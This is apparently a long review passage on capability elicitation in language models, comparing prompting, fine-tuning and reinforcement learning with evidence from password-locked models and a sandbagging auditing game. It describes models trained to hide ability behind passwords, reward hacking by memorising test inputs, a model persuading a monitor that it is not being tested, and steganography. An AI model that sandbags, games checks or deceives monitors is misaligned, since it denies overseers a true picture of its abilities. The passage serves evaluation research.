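Nobody can compute the exact gradient except in toy problems, so training estimates it from a sample of rollouts. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how good such estimates were for simulated robots. They approximated the true gradient from ten million recorded actions and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the usual number at the time. The direction of the estimates correlated poorly with that of the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The estimates got worse as training progressed, but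 the robots kept improving, so a bad estimate slows training without necessarily stopping it.

Part of this decline is expected under the two-outcome model. If the method compares each rollout with the average, then at a 99% success rate about 99% of the expected update comes from the rare failures, and a batch of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing none. At the other extreme, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that when a group has a single success, everything the model learns about success from that group comes from one example.

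The evaluator can reduce gradient noise without generating more rollouts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) finds that eight rollouts from each prompt give a noisier gradient than one rollout from each of eight times as many prompts. GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt because it compares them with each other, so the paper replaces that comparison with a small probe that uses the model's internal states to predict how well the model will do.

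Noise can also hide a real improvement in the training method. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, studied momentum, which means updating the model with a running average of recent gradients rather than just the latest one. They prove that more momentum speeds up training when gradients are exact, unless it is so strong that training overshoots. With sampled gradients the gain still exists on average, but at small learning rates random variation can hide it, which may explain why earlier experiments found no consistent benefit. Most evaluators would leave the momentum setting alone, but giving past gradients more weight than usual modestly raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model, by nearly 2 percentage points.

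### The shape of the landscape

Better gradient estimates don't always help. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* tests this on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent starts in one corner and can walk to a smaller reward in another corner or a larger one in a third. Even though every update used the exact gradient, about 25% of random starting policies ended up heading for the smaller reward. The two solutions were in flat regions of the objective with worse policies between them, so no small change to the policy would take the agent from one to the other.

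Adding a temporary bonus for varied behaviour reduced the failure rate to zero. The bonus worked by changing the shape of the optimisation landscape. Researchers often describe it as a way to encourage exploration, but these experiments involved no sampling, so exploration could not have helped.

Mei and colleagues give an even smaller example, with three answers that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the model initially gives them probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The exact gradient raises the logits of both better answers, but it raises the second-best's more than four times as fast because the model already produces that answer more often. Once the second-best dominates, the training signal favours the best answer over it by a reward difference of only 0.1. Swapping the first two initial probabilities makes training converge quickly. An evaluator could therefore see both good answers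 in the data and still end up with a model that mostly gives the second-best.

### Training that stalls or collapses

Taking larger steps when progress is slow can reduce the success rate. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update points in the right direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls at every update until it reaches zero. They argue that this is plausible for language models because there are vastly more ways to be wrong than to be right. A large step away from one kind of wrong answer can therefore lead to others.

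The largest safe step shrinks as responses get longer and as the success rate approaches 100%. Near 100%, Suk and Duan's theory requires steps to shrink in proportion to the failure rate, but GRPO's steps shrink only with the square root of that rate. So the rescaling that speeds up training near 100% may also make it overshoot there. Suk and Duan offer this as a hypothesis for why some runs stall below 100%.

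The best large-scale evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In their main comparisons, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems with different RL recipes. They fitted a curve to each run's success rate on held-out problems to estimate where it would level off. The recipes levelled off at different success rates, and some became unstable in longer runs.

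One of the biggest differences came from rounding. RL systems often use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision in both programs raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. An evaluator without this fix could have trained until the curve flattened and reported 0.52 as the highest score the model could reach.

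The choice of training objective can affect how varied the model's rollouts remain, so some differences between recipes are not purely about optimisation. The precision fix is closer to a pure optimisation change, although it also affects what the model later samples. Many other choices mainly affected training speed. Three ways of rescaling rewards, including GRPO's, performed about equally well, so the large theoretical differences between them at success rates near 100% may matter little at rates around 60%.

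### Demonstrations that don't suit the model

SFT avoids the problem of comparing rewards, but its success depends on whether the model can use the demonstrations. Redwood Research warns that a model may do much worse by copying people than by using strategies that suit its own strengths. It gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did.

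An experienced programmer might write the merging function in one go, while the model would do best by drafting a version, running it and fixing whatever broke. Training the model to imitate the programmer could discourage the checking it needs. Its outputs would look more and more like the demonstrations, but its pass rate might hardly change.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not fix this. The evaluator could instead train the model on its own successful attempts, if it produces any. Redwood Research raises the more speculative possibility that a future model could learn during a month-long task in ways that training can't reproduce, because the standard training methods for models with a running memory have trouble converging over very long sequences.

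### When training succeeds at the wrong thing

In all these cases the reward measures the right thing, but the model fails to earn it reliably. Training can also fully optimise a reward that doesn't measure the task. If the merging function has to pass ten fixed checks, a model could learn to recognise those ten inputs and return stored answers. Its reward would rise to 100% without the model getting any better at merging meetings.

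Razin and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy from the spread of its scores. Accuracy determines whether a higher score means a better answer. An inaccurate reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The spread determines how fast training can raise the score.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that rewards for maths problems usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code have limited coverage. Besides accepting faulty work, tests can reject valid fixes, as some in SWE-bench Verified did.

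With optimisation difficulty, the training reward usually stays low, rises very slowly or collapses. With a wrong objective, it usually rises as intended, and the fault appears only when someone examines the outputs or scores them in another way. Poor generalisation is a form of optimisation difficulty, but it can look like a wrong objective because the training reward is high there too. Running the same checks on fresh problems will reveal a model that has merely failed to generalise, but if the checks themselves are faulty, its scores on fresh problems may be high as well.

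In some in-between cases, the evaluator has chosen the right reward but the algorithm maximises something else. Many RL algorithms maximise a stand-in for the reward because it is easier to work with. Ilyas and colleagues found that later in training, steps that improved the stand-in often lowered the true reward. For PPO, one of the two algorithms they tested, this happened even with far more samples than usual.

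## What do prompts, demonstrations and rewards each reveal?

An evaluator who suspects that a score is too low can give the model better instructions or tools, correct answers to copy, or grades for its own attempts. Each helps with a different part of the problem.

| Method | What the evaluator must supply | What it mainly relieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that handles tools, memory and retries) | Instructions, worked examples, tools | Exploration difficulty, if somebody thinks of the right prompt | Any habit that survives every prompt tried |
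| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct answers from a person or another model | Exploration difficulty, because the model needn't find a success itself | Optimisation difficulty, if the model imitates the answers badly or fails on new problems |
| Reinforcement learning and expert iteration | A reliable way to grade answers | Unreliability, because training makes occasional successes more frequent | Exploration difficulty, because there must be some successes to start from |

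Much of the evidence on how well each method works comes from the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

For their coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues made a strong programmer by fine-tuning a copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4's solutions. They then trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong copy. Without this step, weak models often made no real attempt at the task, whereas in practice an evaluator can usually get a model at least to try.

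They then trained a fresh copy of Deepseek on two kinds of example:

- the problem alone, followed by Pythia's answer
- the password, the problem and the password again, followed by the strong copy's answer

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop the model from responding to any odd sentence, 80% of the examples with weak answers included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish."

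The locked model's score with the password is the ceiling. The elicitation methods have to recover that performance without the password, with problems that were not used to lock the model.

The main experiments covered four tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 maths problems from the MATH dataset, 3,726 code critiques (explaining what is wrong with a piece of code) and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge. Each score is the share of test problems the model gets right when it always picks its most likely next token, averaged over three random seeds. Three seeds are enough to establish a large gap but not a small one. The scores don't measure *p*, because a model that solves a problem in 30% of random samples can still fail it every time under this rule.

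### What prompting finds

Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their models resist clever prompts, so their experiments are a poor test of prompting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) provides a better one. A red team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and a blue team had to identify those two. The red team had made both, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a password was present. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on security exercises where the model has to find a hidden string using command-line tools.

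In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied heavily on prompting, including worked examples and sixteen system prompts, but Cedar gained less from prompts than the benign 8B model did. The team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models a developer should deploy.

Oak's password was a two-space indent in the text listing its tools. The usual four spaces kept the ability hidden, while two raised Oak's score on the security exercises by 13 percentage points. Any evaluator could have typed two spaces, but few would think to try. The blue team became suspicious of Oak after finding prompts that raised its score by 8 points.

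Cedar and Oak are clear cases of exploration difficulty in the space of prompts, because a working prompt existed and a determined team didn't find it. The blue team also found that apparently unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of benign models, and there were too many combinations of prompt, model and task to repeat each one often enough for statistical confidence. When an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

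Prompts and scaffolding can also make a large difference when nobody has hidden a capability. In June 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 roughly doubled their scores on a set of optimisation tasks when only the prompt and scaffold changed. Each agent had to work out which features of a poem earned high scores from a hidden judge, and could request only a limited number of scores. Telling agents that the task was learnable, and giving them general advice on testing hypotheses, helped them learn more from each score without requesting more scores. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy whenever it tried to submit, and giving the copy its notes, made the search last longer.

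Forcing agents to continue until they had used 95% of the budget was less useful. They spent much of it rescoring the same attempts.

The early stopping looks like exploration difficulty, since the agents had budget left and better answers to find. The improvement in how much they learned from each score is harder to classify, because that learning happens inside a single rollout and doesn't change the weights. The prompt also told agents that near-perfect scores were possible, which an evaluator facing an unfamiliar task may not know.

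### What demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues found that one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the tasks with long answers, and that 512 demonstrations did little better than four. When training on a single demonstration, they tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes over it and chose among these by test score, which may slightly inflate the results.

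Demonstrations reduce exploration difficulty because they put successes into the training data, however rare successes are in the model's own output. The supervised gradient also stays large when *p* is tiny, as in the two-outcome model. But somebody has to supply the right answers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that SFT cannot discover a behaviour that the demonstrations leave out. They also argue that comparing SFT with RL means little unless the researcher says where the demonstrations came from, since SFT can copy a mediocre human answer or the best of a thousand attempts.

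**MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations.** Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers carry more information than short ones and are harder to memorise. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, whereas a single worked solution shows the model hundreds of tokens of competent work. Learning from such short answers is a mild optimisation difficulty. Exploration difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluator had the correct answers and random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

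When the locked model was trained on reference code critiques, it still scored well below its performance with the password. These references were perfect answers by definition, because a critique counted as valid if an automatic measure judged it close enough in meaning to the reference. Greenblatt and colleagues got the locked model very close to its password performance by training it instead on critiques from the strong copy, which had learned to write them partly through RL.

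The shortfall is an optimisation difficulty, since the training data was full of successes. Greenblatt and colleagues think the probable cause is that the model couldn't imitate the references well. An evaluator without the password couldn't have used the strong copy's critiques instead, and obtaining critiques that suited the model would have been an exploration problem.

**Weak demonstrations did not fully restore performance, however many were used.** When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password. They probably did better than Llama-7B because its mistakes are hard to copy exactly. This failure is closer to a wrong objective than to an exploration or optimisation difficulty, because the training data contains many wrong answers and training rewards the model for copying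 them. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so a low score on those tests is weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

### Demonstrations on a different task

An evaluator may have demonstrations for only some kinds of problem. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, this limit often didn't matter. Training on one area of maths was as effective at unlocking the others as training on all of them. Demonstrations of code also helped on maths and vice versa, and transfer was substantial even when each domain had its own password. On MMLU, transfer varied more by subject.

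In the second phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team could fine-tune the models. It had time to train only several of the five, each time on a single successful transcript written by Claude, a stronger model. A transcript answering a hard science question raised Cedar's score on the security exercises by 17 points. For Oak, a transcript of general reasoning raised the general reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve performance on the security exercises.

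Oak was not hiding anything on the reasoning task, so training probably had no underperformance to remove there. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' transfer experiments, the model was locked on both the demonstrated domain and the tested one. The good transfer results may therefore not apply when a model underperforms on one narrow task and the evaluator has demonstrations only for other tasks.

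A demonstration of the right task worked on both models. On every task the blue team tried, it raised Cedar's score above what it scored with the password. It would also have exposed Oak, but the blue team ran out of time to test this. When Taylor and colleagues ran the test after the game, Oak's score on the security exercises rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 from the password.

The other 22 points may be ability that the password didn't bring out, or something the model learned from the transcript. Ordinary models improved too, and one gained 10 points on hard science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

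An evaluator who follows METR's approach wants to know what a model could do after some further training, so these extra gains matter much less to them than to someone asking whether the model was hiding an ability. Better performance after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model was hiding it.

### Rewards without demonstrations

Sometimes people can recognise a good answer even though nobody can write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by giving the training procedure only a grade for each answer, 1 if it was correct and 0 if not.

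Their main method was expert iteration, which they ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model, without the password, wrote one answer to each of 640 problems. They kept the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties, and fine-tuned the model on them. The updated model then wrote the next 640 answers.

How well this works depends on the initial success rate. If 10% of answers are correct, a round produces about 64 successes and the model trains only on correct answers. At 1%, a round produces about six, and random failures fill the other 58 places. Even so, the share of correct answers in the training data is ten times higher than in the model's own output, so the next round can start with a higher success rate. If only one answer in 10,000 is correct, about 94% of rounds produce no successes, and the model then trains on 64 incorrect answers.

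Greenblatt and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. In each round, they sampled two answers to each of 1,100 problems and used only the pairs with different grades. With a 1% success rate, a round gives about 22 useful pairs. With one success in 10,000, a useful pair turns up about once every five rounds, so the 12 rounds they ran would give only about two or three.

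On code and critiques, both methods recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. On maths, where Pythia-1B is very bad, they did much worse. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, which is probably right, since the same procedures worked when the starting answers were better. But a small *p* also weakens the gradient, so a few successes could have occurred with little effect. Counting the correct answers in the early rounds would help to separate the two explanations.

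The clearest failure involved a model locked to imitate a fixed random distribution over tokens. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the model would typically produce even a particular three-token answer less than once in a trillion attempts. As expected, RL had no good behaviour to reinforce, so the failure is almost certainly due to exploration difficulty. However, one such run rose above chance after its first round of DPO. This surprised Greenblatt and colleagues, who suspect a side effect of the locking, discussed below.

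They also tried PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and found it difficult to get working. Expert iteration found successes on code and critiques that PPO should have been able to find too, which points towards optimisation difficulty. But PPO has many settings and the trouble could have been in the implementation, so this classification is little more than a guess.

Training was somewhat faster with graded scores than with pass-or-fail rewards. On code, where GPT-3.5 scored the answers, performance eventually got worse. This was a fault in the objective, because the answers that GPT-3.5 rated most highly weren't always correct.

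### What a reward can do in principle

Li and Liu give a formula that helps to explain why rewards are so powerful when the model samples a success and so useless when it doesn't. RL for language models often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If *a* and *b* are two possible answers with rewards *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*), the best policy under this penalty satisfies

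log[*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*)] = log[*p*₀(*a*) / *p*₀(*b*)] + [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)] / β

where *p*₀ is an answer's probability before training and *q* its probability afterwards.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is correct and earns 1, while the rest earn 0. The starting log-odds of a correct answer are about −9.2. With β = 0.1, the reward adds 10 to the log-odds, and the best policy is correct about 69% of the time. With β = 0.2, it adds 5, and the best policy is correct about 1.5% of the time.

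A weak penalty therefore allows a very rare answer to become the usual one. But the formula describes where training should end up, and the algorithm can only move there if it samples the correct answer and receives the reward of 1. An evaluator who draws 640 answers will probably see no correct ones. Too strong a penalty would limit how common the correct answer could become even after the model had found it, which would be an optimisation failure caused by the evaluator.

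### Demonstrations first, then rewards

The two kinds of training work well together because a few demonstrations can make a model succeed often enough to learn from rewards. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but far from the ceiling, and then used RL. The models often reached high performance in fewer steps than with RL alone. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier than the test scores suggested worked best, possibly because longer imitation makes a model's answers less varied.

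Demonstrations may also only need to teach the format. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, applied RL to search tasks with and without earlier SFT. Without SFT, the model produced fewer validly formatted actions and cut more of its answers short. *ACLArena* credits SFT with teaching the basic actions and RL with most of the later gains in ability. The result without SFT resembles exploration difficulty, because an agent that never issues a valid search request will score zero however well it could have used the results. But the share of valid actions fell during RL, which suggests that RL itself was also doing harm.

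The content of the demonstrations also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B with RL under difficult conditions, such as with very few problems or with the model's own majority vote in place of a correct answer. Llama learned substantially only if it had first trained on demonstrations with written-out reasoning. Demonstrations without the reasoning did not have the same effect.

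Even with the reasoning, Llama needed extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of relevant text to improve in all the conditions. That much training can teach a model a lot, so the final score is weak evidence of what the original Llama could do.

### Are locked models too easy to unlock?

A real hidden ability may be much harder to recover than the ones in any of the password experiments. A locked model can follow a simple rule, to write well if the password is there and badly if not, and training may only have to remove that rule. The model has also just been trained on thousands of examples of the strong behaviour, so good answers may be easier to elicit than they would be from an ordinary model. And because the weak model learned by imitating the strong one, its bad answers still give RL a useful signal.

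Some of the results support this objection. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning locked models on more of the weak model's *bad* answers slightly raised their scores. Greenblatt and colleagues call this gain spurious, and it's too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that the locks were fragile.

One test of the objection used a toy task that applied simple functions to four digits in sequence. The weak version of the task replaced 16 of the 32 functions with ones that did nothing. Some models were locked after learning the full task, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent, though still not much. These models had only 18 million parameters, so the factor may not hold for large ones.

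In another variation, the trigger was the language and notation of the problem instead of a password. A model that was good at maths in English and bad at it in Spanish was just as easy to unlock.

Redwood Research gives a reason to expect easy unlocking outside these experiments too. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and models stop refusing requests after very few training examples. If removing one line of reasoning is enough to improve performance, training should quickly make that change, whatever caused the reasoning.

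The argument applies best when a single habit is hiding an intact skill. It applies less well to an agent that performs badly because it plans poorly, gives up early and misreads its tools. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate ones, because good answers may be less prominent in a model that fails by accident.

How well some methods work depends on how the ability was hidden. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, hoping to disrupt whatever was holding their scores down. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of about 9% in relative terms on tasks where the models were underperforming, compared with 4% where they weren't. In models that had only been prompted to underperform, noise typically doubled the score. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had unlocked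 some password-locked models in earlier research, but it had no effect on Cedar or Oak.

The one-demonstration result is therefore best treated as a favourable case. The finding that RL depends on early successes is more likely to hold for natural failures, because it follows from how the training works. Natural failures may even be harder for RL, since a model's ordinary bad answers may not include an occasional good one.

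### When human demonstrations mislead

A model can do worse by copying a person than by working in its own way, as with the experienced programmer and the merging function. SFT penalises every departure from the demonstration, including improvements, so training on an expert who succeeds 60% of the time can lower a model to that rate when its own approach would have succeeded 90% of the time.

The agents that checked their scores so often on RE-Bench show that a model's working habits can differ from a person's. Models' knowledge also differs from people's. Redwood Research imagines a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous social media account from their writing style, and uses this to convince an automated monitor that the situation is not a test. A human demonstrator in a hurry probably wouldn't know whose account it was, so no demonstration would contain the trick.

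People can narrow the gap by working slowly. Redwood Research points out that an expert could spend a week preparing an example of something an AI agent does in five minutes. This should help when the model is faster than the expert but not much better, though it won't help if the expert doesn't know that a better strategy exists.

Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop a distinctive way of thinking, and that training them to copy another model's transcripts as demonstrations could disrupt it. They add that nobody may be able to produce an ideal demonstration for open-ended work such as research.

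Most of this is argument, with little direct evidence. The critiques and the Llama-7B answers show that unsuitable or weak demonstrations can keep a model below a level it is known to be able to reach, but AI models rather than humans wrote both sets. A direct test would compare a model trained on human demonstrations with the same model trained on its own best attempts, on a task where the model's best strategy differs from the human one.

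Rewards avoid the problem in principle, because the model can try strategies that no person would demonstrate. But the grader still has to recognise good work, and the number of possible strategies may be enormous. Redwood Research's example is steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary text. A model may be much better at some of the many ways to do this than at others, and people may not be able to guess which.

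As a compromise, people can suggest strategies without demonstrating them. Redwood Research proposes training a second model to generate the suggestions that people would make after long thought, and a third to check that the model being tested has followed them. If the results still look suspiciously poor, a person writes a demonstration. This brings back the limits of human strategies, but only where the search has failed.

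## Does reinforcement learning find new behaviour or make known behaviour more reliable?

Because RL reinforces only what a model samples, researchers disagree about whether it can take a model beyond what it could already do. The answer affects how an evaluator should spend a fixed budget. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, an evaluator can sample the *base model* (the model before RL) a few hundred times per task, list the tasks it solves at least once, and use that list to predict what RL could make reliable. If RL can also lead to successes that the base model almost never produces, the list will miss some tasks, and the evaluator may have to run RL to identify them.

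Most of the evidence comes from maths and code, where a program can check the answers.

### Where the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions of them. For maths, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and sampled as many as 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, *k*, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128. Tests on code and on maths problems with pictures showed the same pattern, though most of these tests started from instruction-tuned models.

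Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give figures that locate the crossing more closely. They trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and tested them on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. These are the shares of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts:

| *k* | 4B base | 4B after RL | 8B base | 8B after RL |
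|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Both pairs cross between 128 and 256 attempts, and the differences at 256 are small.

In some of Yue and colleagues' results, the base model did not clearly overtake the RL-trained models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms and gave the base model and each trained version 256 attempts per problem. On 821 held-out competition problems, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained versions solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH-500, all six trained versions scored slightly above the base model. In these runs, RL roughly preserved the set of solvable problems while more than doubling accuracy on a single attempt.

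The overlap between the solved problems is more informative than the totals. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a similar comparison on coding problems, the trained model solved only one problem that its starting model had missed.

Even if the base model's successes set the limit on what training can achieve, training can stop well short of it. On the held-out problems, the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Part of this gap is due to exploration difficulty, because these runs sampled eight rollouts per prompt, and a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts yields a success in only about 3% of groups of eight. Part is probably due to optimisation difficulty on problems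 where successes were common. The averages don't show how much each contributes.

### Guessing, contamination and compute

Lucky guesses can inflate scores at large *k*. Picking AIME answers uniformly at random would solve 23% of problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. A base model may benefit more from luck than its trained version because its answers vary more. Zhang and colleagues' 4B base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at a problem, compared with 8.0 after RL.

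Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school maths set GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could guess without written reasoning. Of the six remaining problems they could judge, five had a valid solution. These checks make guessing an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but they cover few of the hardest problems. Guessing is much less of a worry in the code results.

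Contamination could also help the base model. If its training text included some of the AIME 2024 answers, its reach would seem wider than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from their RL data, but that couldn't change what Qwen3 had already seen in pretraining.

Comparing equal numbers of attempts gives the trained model one advantage, because it uses more tokens per attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the 4B model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens before RL and 6,504 after it. The base model therefore used about as many tokens in 256 attempts as the trained model did in 128, and it solved more problems (61.6% against 57.1%). With half as many tokens, the two are almost level. The base model thus catches up sooner on equal tokens than it appears to in the table.

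Training also requires many rollouts. Yue and colleagues' longest run used 450 steps of 1,024 rollouts, or about 460,000 in total, while sampling all 821 held-out problems 256 times takes about 210,000. But the evaluator only has to train the model once and can then use it on any number of new tasks.

### Similar scores without training

If RL mainly concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, which researchers call *sharpening*, a different way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, "power sampling", aims to draw complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

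Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has only three possible answers. One begins with "First" and has a probability of 44%, while the other two begin with "Let" and have 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers and rescaling them raises the first answer to 55%. Doing the same to the probabilities of the opening words lowers it to 38%, because "Let" has a combined probability of 56%.

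No one can list every possible answer, so the sampler works by revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. The sampler then keeps or rejects the new version, using the probabilities the base model assigns to both versions. It repeats this process ten times before moving to the next block. It never checks whether the answer is right.

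The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to those from GRPO training on maths problems:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (short programs) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500, so changing a single setting gave much of the apparent benefit of RL. Karan and Du also report that power sampling led GRPO by nearly 60 points on HumanEval with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. That lead is less impressive than it sounds, because GRPO had made Phi worse at programming, lowering its score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

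Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The result has not carried over well to harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, power sampling recovered only 18% of RL's gain on MATH-500, and on AIME it did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. The baseline explains part of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues measured from a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some of the benefit of sharpening. But Karan and Du's sampler closed 61% of the remaining gap to GRPO even when measured from the low-temperature score.

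The sampler may have failed on long answers. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason: revising from random positions wastes most of the effort, because the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain. The AIME result therefore doesn't show that a better sampler would fail.

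Power sampling can only find answers that are already likely under the model. If the right answer appears once in 10,000 rollouts and a wrong one appears half the time, sharpening the distribution makes the right one even rarer. RL can make it more common, as long as training samples it at least occasionally.

### What RL changed in the answers

Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid of the 4B base model and its RL-trained version. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, the hybrid used the trained model's choice; otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. That increase was 90.5% of the gain from RL.

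The trained model habitually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. An evaluator could make that change without any training. The trained model's later choices were harder to imitate. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to copy the trained model's habit of stopping to reconsider, cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of the hybrid's successes, three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording.

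This looks more like better judgement at a few points than a new way of doing maths. But those choices redirected the whole answer, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. A trained model's score at large *k* can therefore understate the value of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid found solutions that the base model couldn't reach. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token.

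### The case for discovery

By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *ProRL*, that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. In their own longer run, accuracy on a single attempt at the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3% between steps 150 and 450, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. A few hundred steps on a small model is limited evidence about much larger training runs.

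RL has found new strategies in other domains, most famously in Go. Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models might differ. There are far more possible texts than possible games, and pretraining steers the model towards familiar kinds of answer. Most answers that depart from these are nonsense and earn no reward. Yue and colleagues expect RL to find more new behaviour in agents that interact with an environment over many turns than in models that submit one answer.

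Even if RL only makes individual steps more reliable, it could help a model discover solutions to long tasks that the base model would almost never find. In the earlier example of ten choices, each correct 30% of the time, the base model completes the whole task about six times in a million. Suppose training on shorter tasks raises the success rate for each choice to 60%. The model then completes the whole task about 0.6% of the time, roughly a thousand times as often. In 256 attempts, the base model has about a 0.15% chance of succeeding at least once, while the trained model has about a 79% chance.

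Before training, the model commonly produced each correct step but almost never the complete solution. RL therefore sharpened the individual steps, though it could also be described as discovering the solution. An evaluator who sampled only complete rollouts from the base model would have missed what RL could elicit. Although hypothetical, this example is a reason not to apply crossovers measured on single maths answers to tasks with hundreds of steps.

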